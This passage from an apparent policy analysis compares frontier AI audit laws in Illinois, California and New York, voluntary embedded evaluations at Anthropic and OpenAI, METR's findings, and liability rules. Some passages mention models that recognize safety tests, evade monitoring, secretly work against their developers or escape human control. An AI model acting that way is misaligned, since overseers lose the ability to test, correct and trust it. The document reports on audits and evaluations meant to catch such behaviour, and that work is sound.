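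The second company promises tests in four areas of risk before every release and sets its thresholds much lower. It releases ten models, so it must run 40 tests. It finishes 38 on time and runs the other two a week after release. The auditor must decide whether the two late tests are material and whether 38 out of 40 amounts to substantial compliance. If both tests were for minor updates, the company probably did substantially comply, but if one was the biological weapons test for its most capable model, an auditor could reasonably conclude that it did not.

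Anyone comparing the two reports could conclude that the first company is safer. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, acknowledged to Dougherty (2026) that a company can do everything in its framework and the model can still be "a risky thing to have out in the world" (*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

The auditor can still criticize a weak framework in some ways. A framework that omits one of the ten required topics doesn't comply, even if the company follows it faithfully. The ban on false statements can also lead the auditor to examine safety evidence. If the first company had announced that none of its models could help a novice make a weapon, the auditor would have to compare that claim with the volunteer results. Without such a public claim, the auditor would have no similar reason to mention those results.

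The Illinois audit can verify whether safeguards work, as Cooley says AI audits do, only where the company has made a promise specific enough to test. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes a company's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" as an example of wording that nobody can meaningfully audit.

Anthropic proposed a more demanding plan in June 2026, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). An independent evaluator would get access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main claims, including its estimate of the overall risk. Such an evaluator would have noticed the problem with the first company's threshold.

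A reasonable argument for the narrower audit is that experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety, so an auditor who had to judge it would in effect be writing the standard. Because the audit is narrower, however, a clean report is weak evidence that a company's models are safe.

### What the state and the public get to read

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company redacts the report itself, on the same grounds as for its other documents.

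DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The act gives the agency and the attorney general access on request, but only "with redactions", which adds almost nothing to the copy they already have. The bill's May 11 text would have let officials see everything except what federal law required the company to remove. The Illinois General Assembly's May 19 amendment replaced that limit with the company's usual grounds for redaction. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted records.

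So an official could receive a report in which the company has blacked out the most important deviation. The company's explanation of the redaction might be enough to prompt an investigation. The company must still keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. The act also exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

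An auditor who thought the company had hidden something serious would have little protection if they reported it. The company can bind the auditor to confidentiality, and the act's whistleblower protections cover only employees. California's SB 53 has the same gap. After legislators removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the law no longer protected auditors or red-teamers, the outside testers who try to make a model misbehave. Illinois could solve much of this problem by having the auditor send the full report directly to the attorney general.

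### The audits that California and New York dropped

When legislators dropped the planned audits from SB 53 in September 2025 to satisfy the bill's opponents, the Assembly committee noted that the requirement matched the emphasis on independent evaluation in the report Newsom had commissioned, and it didn't argue against audits. At that stage, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

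New York dropped its audit provision during months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern center. The amended act doesn't require an audit, as Cooley says, but some accounts still say it does. Dougherty, for example, describes a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply.

Illinois nearly passed a much weaker version of the audit requirement. The May 11 text would have started audits in 2027 and required only that they be "consistent with best practices", with no rules on the auditor's competence or independence. At a May 13 committee hearing, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, fairly complained that nothing in the text would stop "my next-door neighbor" from doing the audit.

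The sponsor then added the rules on competence, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and delayed the start to 2028. These changes kept out unqualified auditors but also reduced what the state could see. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that the amendments responded to requests from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

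OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, although the audit would apply to them. Opponents included NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. TechNet, a group of technology executives, still objected to the audit after the amendments.

### The objections in Illinois

The audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called it an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, but if it cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Kudon also argued that $500 million is "actually not that much money" as AI grows. That may prove true, but a company that size can afford a lawyer. The audit may be a heavier burden on staff time than on budgets, because the people best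 able to answer an auditor's questions are the ones who test the models.

Kudon's other complaint was that Illinois had broken an understanding that three states would follow the same framework in the first year. The audit requirement sets Illinois apart but doesn't create conflicting duties, because one framework can still serve all three states.

Companies also worry that an auditor's files could leak, and Cooley warns that a report could guide regulators' investigations and become evidence in lawsuits. The act's security rules address the risk of leaks well. The legal risk is a weak argument against the audit, since the public benefits when regulators learn that a company has broken its promises, but it does give companies a reason to redact heavily and involve their lawyers early.

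The objection about missing standards is stronger. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" doesn't help much, because the accounting profession wrote the standards of that name for financial statements. The NYU Stern center replies that auditors would only measure a company against its own framework, and that there is time to develop methods before 2028.

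That reply works for many of the auditor's tasks. An auditor can check whether a test took place before a release by looking at the dates, without needing a theory of AI safety. The reply works less well for assessing internal controls or for frameworks full of words like "adequate", where two competent auditors could easily disagree. The center suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, which would be inexpensive and helpful.

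Opponents also doubted that enough qualified auditors exist. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated in May 2026 that the field had about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Audits will be few, perhaps eight or ten a year, so by 2028 the country needs only a few dozen people who understand frontier models well and don't depend on the companies that build them. Many of the obvious candidates used to work at those companies and may still own shares in them.

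### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even when the true level was well above it.

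The researchers changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

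Illinois uses an arrangement close to the one that failed in Gujarat, in which the company picks the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it the next year. The ban on tying payment to results prevents crude bribery, but an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract. That worry could be acute in such a small market. If four firms split eight developers evenly, a firm that lost one client would lose half its business.

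Financial auditing has the same basic conflict and a longer record. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that reputation keeps accounting firms honest, since a single fraud can destroy one. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The case supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because Andersen had an excellent reputation to lose and still approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

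Congress responded in 2002 by limiting consulting and creating a public board that inspects auditors' work. In 2023, the board found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of the audits it examined, usually too little evidence for the auditor's opinion. The board deliberately picks risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. These deficiencies occurred even though the auditors had detailed standards, professional licenses and a regulator checking their files, none of which the first Illinois auditors will have for AI safety.

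The audit still has some value. Pollution readings in Gujarat were easy to invent, but a frontier developer's emails, logs and release dates would be harder to fake because many employees could contradict them. Illinois could also amend the act to copy the parts of the experiment that seem most promising. Its agency already collects fees from large developers, so it could pay auditors from the same fund and assign them from an approved list.

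### How much assurance an audit gives

Two honest auditors can sign similar reports after doing very different amounts of work. If a framework required 100 checks and the company skipped five, an auditor who examined 20 of the 100 at random would have a 32% chance of missing all five. An auditor who examined 50 would have less than a 3% chance. Sampling also depends on a complete list of required checks, so an auditor won't find a skipped check on a model the company never mentioned.

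Accountants distinguish between levels of assurance. In a full audit, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly stated. In a limited review, the accountant reports only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. Illinois calls its check an audit but doesn't specify how much evidence the auditor needs.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the lowest, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies considerably on what the company provides. At the highest, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels would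 need tools and access that auditors don't yet have.

A scale like this would make the Illinois reports easier to compare. The act requires each report to describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, so readers may be able to work out roughly where an audit belongs on the scale, unless the company redacts that part. But a company has little reason to pay for a deeper audit than the act requires, because the extra work can only turn up more deviations.

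### Building a profession of AI auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 to create a profession of third-party AI auditors, but it doesn't yet require anyone to use them. Newsom said that recent incidents had reinforced the need for safeguards (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

The first law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for the designation and procedures for revoking it. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff and is free from control by the companies it assesses. As in Illinois, those companies can pay the organization, but the payment terms cannot depend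 on the result.

The law explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organizations. A developer might still do so to reassure customers or prepare for a lawsuit. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit done under an approved standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

An earlier version of the law would have created a state commission to write two kinds of standard, one for minimum legal compliance and an advanced one for systems that went substantially further. The advanced standard would have covered whether a system's level of risk was appropriate for its purpose, which the Illinois audit does not check. The final law includes neither the commission nor the standards.

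The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. Its conflict-of-interest rules are broader than Illinois's because they cover business and employment relationships as well as financial ones.

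The rules for auditors are also weaker than in an earlier draft, which barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the final law, an auditor can't seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit but can do so the day after it ends. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules because their state board already regulates them.

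California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and its registry opens a year later, so the first Illinois auditors will start work without either. Later, a California designation could help a firm show the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires. From 2029, an Illinois audit of a San Francisco company might also need a registered auditor, because California requires the same framework.

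Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study licensing verification organizations and recommend a bill, which the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027. According to DLA Piper, SB 384 has state officials evaluate whether such a system is feasible and what effects it would have. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organizations and require large frontier developers to hire them.

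Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The Illinois auditors should use that year to decide what counts as a material deviation and how many records to check, preferably before a client presses for a particular answer.

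## Outside assessors invited by companies, and whether their work would satisfy the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, more than a year before Illinois begins requiring audits. No state law requires these arrangements. Each company negotiates what its assessors can see and publish, and the terms vary widely.

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release, when its training was nearly complete. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model that works against its developer could also do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Some risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for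 example on whether the company monitors every copy in use.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

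### What the agreements allow

| Company and assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of its behavior | METR publishes, and OpenAI can redact confidential information |
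| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and researchers | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| OpenAI and Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with no results on models used only internally |
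| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR has roughly the same tools at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

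Anthropic compares this arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. But banks, unlike Anthropic, can't choose their examiners or ask them to leave. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It gives both less access and narrower publishing rights than it gives METR.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the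 full report.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, can't publish findings based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

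Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and supplies devices and office space. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a more commercial role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

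NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible assessors. The terms may improve, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up with broader access in early 2027.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

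The most substantial result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. If each model does more of the work of building the next, models could gain dangerous abilities faster than a company can prepare safeguards for them.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the scores covered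 unreleased models, which METR neither asked to try nor received access to.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the evidence was a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models had improved on this score 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 estimate. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned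 to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of improvement doubled, AI would have added 0.8 of the old rate and everything else 0.2. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. That was sensible, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

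Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in its October announcement. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence and describe some of it in general terms. Redactions were much less of a problem in an earlier METR exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

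Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to give it the unredacted report. The company's UK head, White (2026), conceded in a letter of December 4 that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risks of faster AI research. But it also matches the company's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot judge how much of the redacted evidence needed protection.

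### How METR's account differed from Anthropic's

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that covers automated research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version, which METR saw, was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", Brinsa reports.

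METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of one of the company's models automating research was very low, but found the evidence for that conclusion inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its view partly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

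These disagreements matter because some critics doubt METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Its published criticism is fairly good evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. It also doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, since it reports raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority is harder to answer.

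### METR's assessment as an Illinois audit

The table shows how METR's work would compare with the conditions in the Illinois General Assembly's text if METR did exactly the same work in 2028 and Anthropic submitted the result as its yearly audit.

| Illinois condition | METR's assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has a financial interest in the other | No payment, and Anthropic's policy is that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity | Probably meets |
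| Payment doesn't depend on the result | No payment | Meets |
| Competence, including experience with frontier safety experts | Years of testing frontier models | Probably meets |
| Generally accepted auditing standards | METR chose its own methods | Unclear |
| All materials reasonably necessary | Extensive internal data, but Anthropic could refuse requests | Unclear |
| Subject is compliance with the framework and transparency duties | Subject is the speed of AI research | Fails |
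| Report covers compliance, deviations and internal controls | Report covers acceleration, evidence and methods | Fails |
| Report lists staff and their conflicts of interest | METR has disclosed staff ties in general terms | Unclear |
| Lead auditor signs and certifies the results | The citation credits METR as an organization | Unclear |
| Company publishes the report and a summary, and sends the report to two state offices | METR published it | Fails as it stands |
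| Redactions must be necessary on listed grounds | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Fails as agreed |

Several of these problems would be easy to fix. A named METR employee could sign the report, and Anthropic could post a copy on its own website and send it to the state. The report's subject is the main obstacle, because METR would have to write a different report that said whether Anthropic had substantially complied with the law.

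METR's free use of Anthropic's models probably isn't a financial interest, because it gives METR no stake in how well the company does. Accenture would be a harder case, because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether that arrangement counts as one.

METR might not want to conduct mandated audits. In a post written before the 2026 agreements, METR said that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". An accounting firm could instead lead the audit and hire safety specialists.

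An audit required by law wouldn't necessarily have revealed more of the evidence. Information that could help rivals train better models would probably qualify as a trade secret, so Anthropic could remove much of the same material from the audit report, including the copy for state officials. The voluntary agreement was better in one respect, because it gave METR an explicit right to disclose that redactions affected its conclusions, which Illinois doesn't give the auditor.

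### What each kind of check would miss

A company's framework might promise to test every new model for attempts to evade monitoring. The company could run the test on time, the model could pass, and an Illinois auditor could confirm both facts. An embedded assessor might then read the model's written reasoning and find that the model recognized the test in most trials. The company would have kept its promise, but it would have learned very little about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

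Transluce's pilot could find a problem like this because it examines how well OpenAI's tests detect deception. Apollo will investigate whether training rewarded models for undermining their developer's controls, and whether models have tried to do so during internal use. An Illinois auditor would examine these questions only if the company had raised them in its framework or public statements.

An embedded assessor could just as easily miss a breach of the law. Suppose the same company releases 12 updated models in a year and forgets to publish a transparency report for one of them. It also releases a model before the committee named in its framework has approved the remaining risk. An assessor studying one training run has no reason to look at either record, but a compliance auditor would routinely check both.

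An Illinois auditor and an embedded assessor could both review a statement like Anthropic's sentence about a factor of 2. If it appeared in a report published under the act, the auditor would have to check it against the ban on misleading statements. Anthropic's sentence would probably comply, since it matched the company's central estimate. The ban might not even cover it, because faster research isn't one of the listed kinds of catastrophic risk. An embedded assessor can criticize such a sentence without having to prove a violation.

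An invited assessment can also help a company comply with the law. A large developer's framework and transparency reports must both cover its use of outside evaluators. If a company promised in its framework to let an outside group examine each major training run, the Illinois auditor would have to check that it had done so, and the company could no longer drop the arrangement quietly.

Evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman has pointed out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" more confidently than the science allows. Cotra explains that companies don't yet make structured claims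 about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. These limits favor the narrow Illinois audit for judging compliance. They are also a reason to want assessors who publish their evidence, since other researchers need to see a method to improve it.

### California's ASSURE Act

On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would amend SB 53 to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Both houses of the legislature would still have to pass the bill, and Governor Newsom's successor would decide whether to sign it, because Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

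Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) would have the state, rather than the company, assign evaluators to large frontier developers. This would remove much of the conflict of interest in both the Illinois audit and the voluntary agreements, since an evaluator who reported unfavorable findings wouldn't depend on the company for the next invitation. It would also address Gyges's complaint that a company can revoke METR's role whenever it likes.

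The bill would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, which could bring in many of the 2026 Claude models that fall below the current threshold. It would also define large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of defining them by revenue. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could therefore have to meet all the duties. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so some fairly small companies could become frontier developers, but the strictest rules would apply only to those that also exceeded the $100 million spending threshold.

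The bill would also change what developers have to do:

- They would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- Reportable incidents would include loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any of these, including the Hugging Face attack, met SB 53's reporting threshold.
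- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a catastrophic risk. The acceleration that METR studied at Anthropic would then be much more central to the law, instead of largely outside it.

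The bill's co-sponsors are the California Department of Justice, Attorney General Rob Bonta, and the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author. Several employees of companies the bill would regulate have welcomed it, including Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it urgent and said he hoped Google would support it. These individual views do not commit their employers.

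Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but thinks it has technical problems to fix. Mowshowitz also expects critics to call it regulatory capture, meaning a law that protects big companies by burdening their smaller rivals. That charge looks weak because the most expensive duties would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The lower computing threshold makes the charge slightly stronger, since it would add duties for some smaller developers.

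A stronger objection follows from Cotra's argument. TechNet complained that Illinois auditors would make subjective judgments without agreed standards, and a state evaluator judging whether a model is safe would have to make far more of them. California would also have to find evaluators who understand frontier models, don't own shares in the companies that make them and will work for what the state can arrange to pay. Placing evaluators inside the companies would not be enough to inform the public. Anthropic gave METR extensive access and then removed most of the best evidence, so much would depend on who could redact a state evaluator's findings and whether officials could read the full version.

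## When following other rules counts as compliance

A frontier developer usually has several sets of rules to follow. It may have signed the European Union's code of practice, agreed to let a federal agency test its models, and published a framework for California. The table shows four ways in which one set of rules can affect another.

| Legal relation | What it means for the developer | Example |
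|---|---|---|
| Deemed compliance | Meeting one set of rules counts as meeting another, which stays in force | The Illinois clause on federal standards |
| Liability shield | Meeting certain conditions blocks some lawsuits over harm | Illinois SB 3444, a separate bill |
| Cumulative duties | Meeting one law leaves every other legal duty in place | The Illinois clause on other laws |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state law, so the state can't enforce it | The draft Great American AI Act |

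Under either deemed compliance or full preemption, a company may only have to follow a federal rule. If it breaks that rule, the state can still sue under deemed compliance, but full preemption makes the state duty unenforceable.

### Federal standards that Illinois could accept

The Illinois act tells the state's emergency management agency to designate, on its website, one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers can follow instead of the act. Under the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text, a federal document must:

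- set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter;
- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act;
- require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, on terms substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

The statute also specifies that the federal document doesn't have to require reports to Illinois. A company could therefore report an incident only to a federal agency and still comply.

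For a federal law to qualify, its audit must cover the company's catastrophic risk assessment and incident reporting. Illinois's own audit covers the framework and transparency duties but not the incident deadlines, so a federal law that copied the Illinois audit requirement word for word might not qualify.

A developer must declare to the agency that it intends to use a designated federal standard. Until it revokes the declaration, it complies with the Illinois act "to the extent that" it meets that standard. Failing to meet the standard violates the act.

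Filing a declaration can leave a developer worse off. Suppose a designated federal rule requires incident reports within 48 hours, and a developer that has filed a declaration reports after 60 hours. It has met the ordinary Illinois deadline of 72 hours but has still violated the Illinois act. It is less clear whether the state could fine the developer, because the penalty section lists particular failures, and missing a stricter federal deadline isn't one of them.

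The words "to the extent that" are also open to dispute. A developer might claim that meeting the federal standard excuses it from the whole act, including the whistleblower rules and the yearly disclosure statement. The better reading is probably that compliance excuses the developer only from duties the federal standard also covers. Otherwise, a federal document on incidents and audits could cancel employee protections it never mentions.

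California and New York have narrower versions that cover only incident reporting. A developer that follows a designated federal rule must still meet the state's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. Neither version requires equivalent audits, since neither state mandates audits.

If Congress passed a law that only required incident reports within 72 hours, California and New York could probably accept it for incident reporting. Illinois couldn't, because the law wouldn't require an audit. The Illinois clause offers developers more than the other two states' clauses, but a federal document must meet more requirements to qualify.

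### Could a voluntary standard or testing agreement qualify?

Illinois accepts guidance documents that state standards, so a federal standard can qualify without being binding. If a federal agency published a suitable voluntary standard, a developer's declaration would make it enforceable under state law.

The document must "require" audits, but voluntary guidance doesn't require anything. The Illinois agency could read "require" to include a standard that nobody can meet without an audit. That seems reasonable, since the clause would otherwise rarely apply to guidance documents.

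The case for counting a private testing agreement as compliance is much weaker. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the federal government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models. Each agreement is a contract with one company, not a law, regulation or guidance document, and it provides for tests rather than audits.

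The White House set up another voluntary arrangement in June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, certain developers can share models with the government before release so that officials can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity.

The table applies the Illinois conditions to these and other candidates.

| Candidate | Incident reporting | Independent audits | Could Illinois designate it? |
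|---|---|---|---|
| The US government's AI Risk Management Framework | No equivalent deadline | Not required | No |
| A company's testing agreement with CAISI | Not its main purpose | Government tests instead | No, and it is the wrong kind of document |
| The June 2026 arrangement for sharing models | Not its main purpose | Government assessment instead | Very unlikely |
| The Great American AI Act, if Congress passed the June draft | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in emergencies | Every six months | Doubtful, because Illinois normally allows 72 hours |
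| The EU code of practice | Has its own deadlines | Includes some outside evaluation | No, because it isn't federal |

No state appears to have designated any document so far. The Illinois act isn't in force yet, and no current federal law requires audits like the ones it describes. Under the act, the agency "shall" designate at least one document, but it can't lawfully do so until a document meets the conditions.

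### The liability shield in Illinois SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, in the same legislative session that produced the Illinois safety act. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention.

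To get the protection, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The bill would not have protected a developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, where recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. It would therefore have blocked claims of negligence, or failure to take reasonable care, against developers that met these conditions.

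Suppose a company runs every test in its protocol, but an engineer carelessly misreads one result. The company releases the model, and a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen that kills 300 people. The mistake was probably negligent but not reckless, so the bill would have shielded the company from paying damages to the victims' families. The shield applied only to the worst disasters, so if the pathogen had killed 60 people, injured nobody else and caused little property damage, the families could have sued for negligence.

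Its other routes to protection were easier still. A developer with a similar safety protocol would have met the publication conditions by doing either of the following:

- agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice;
- signing an agreement that let a federal agency study and evaluate its models and release information about evaluations of public ones.

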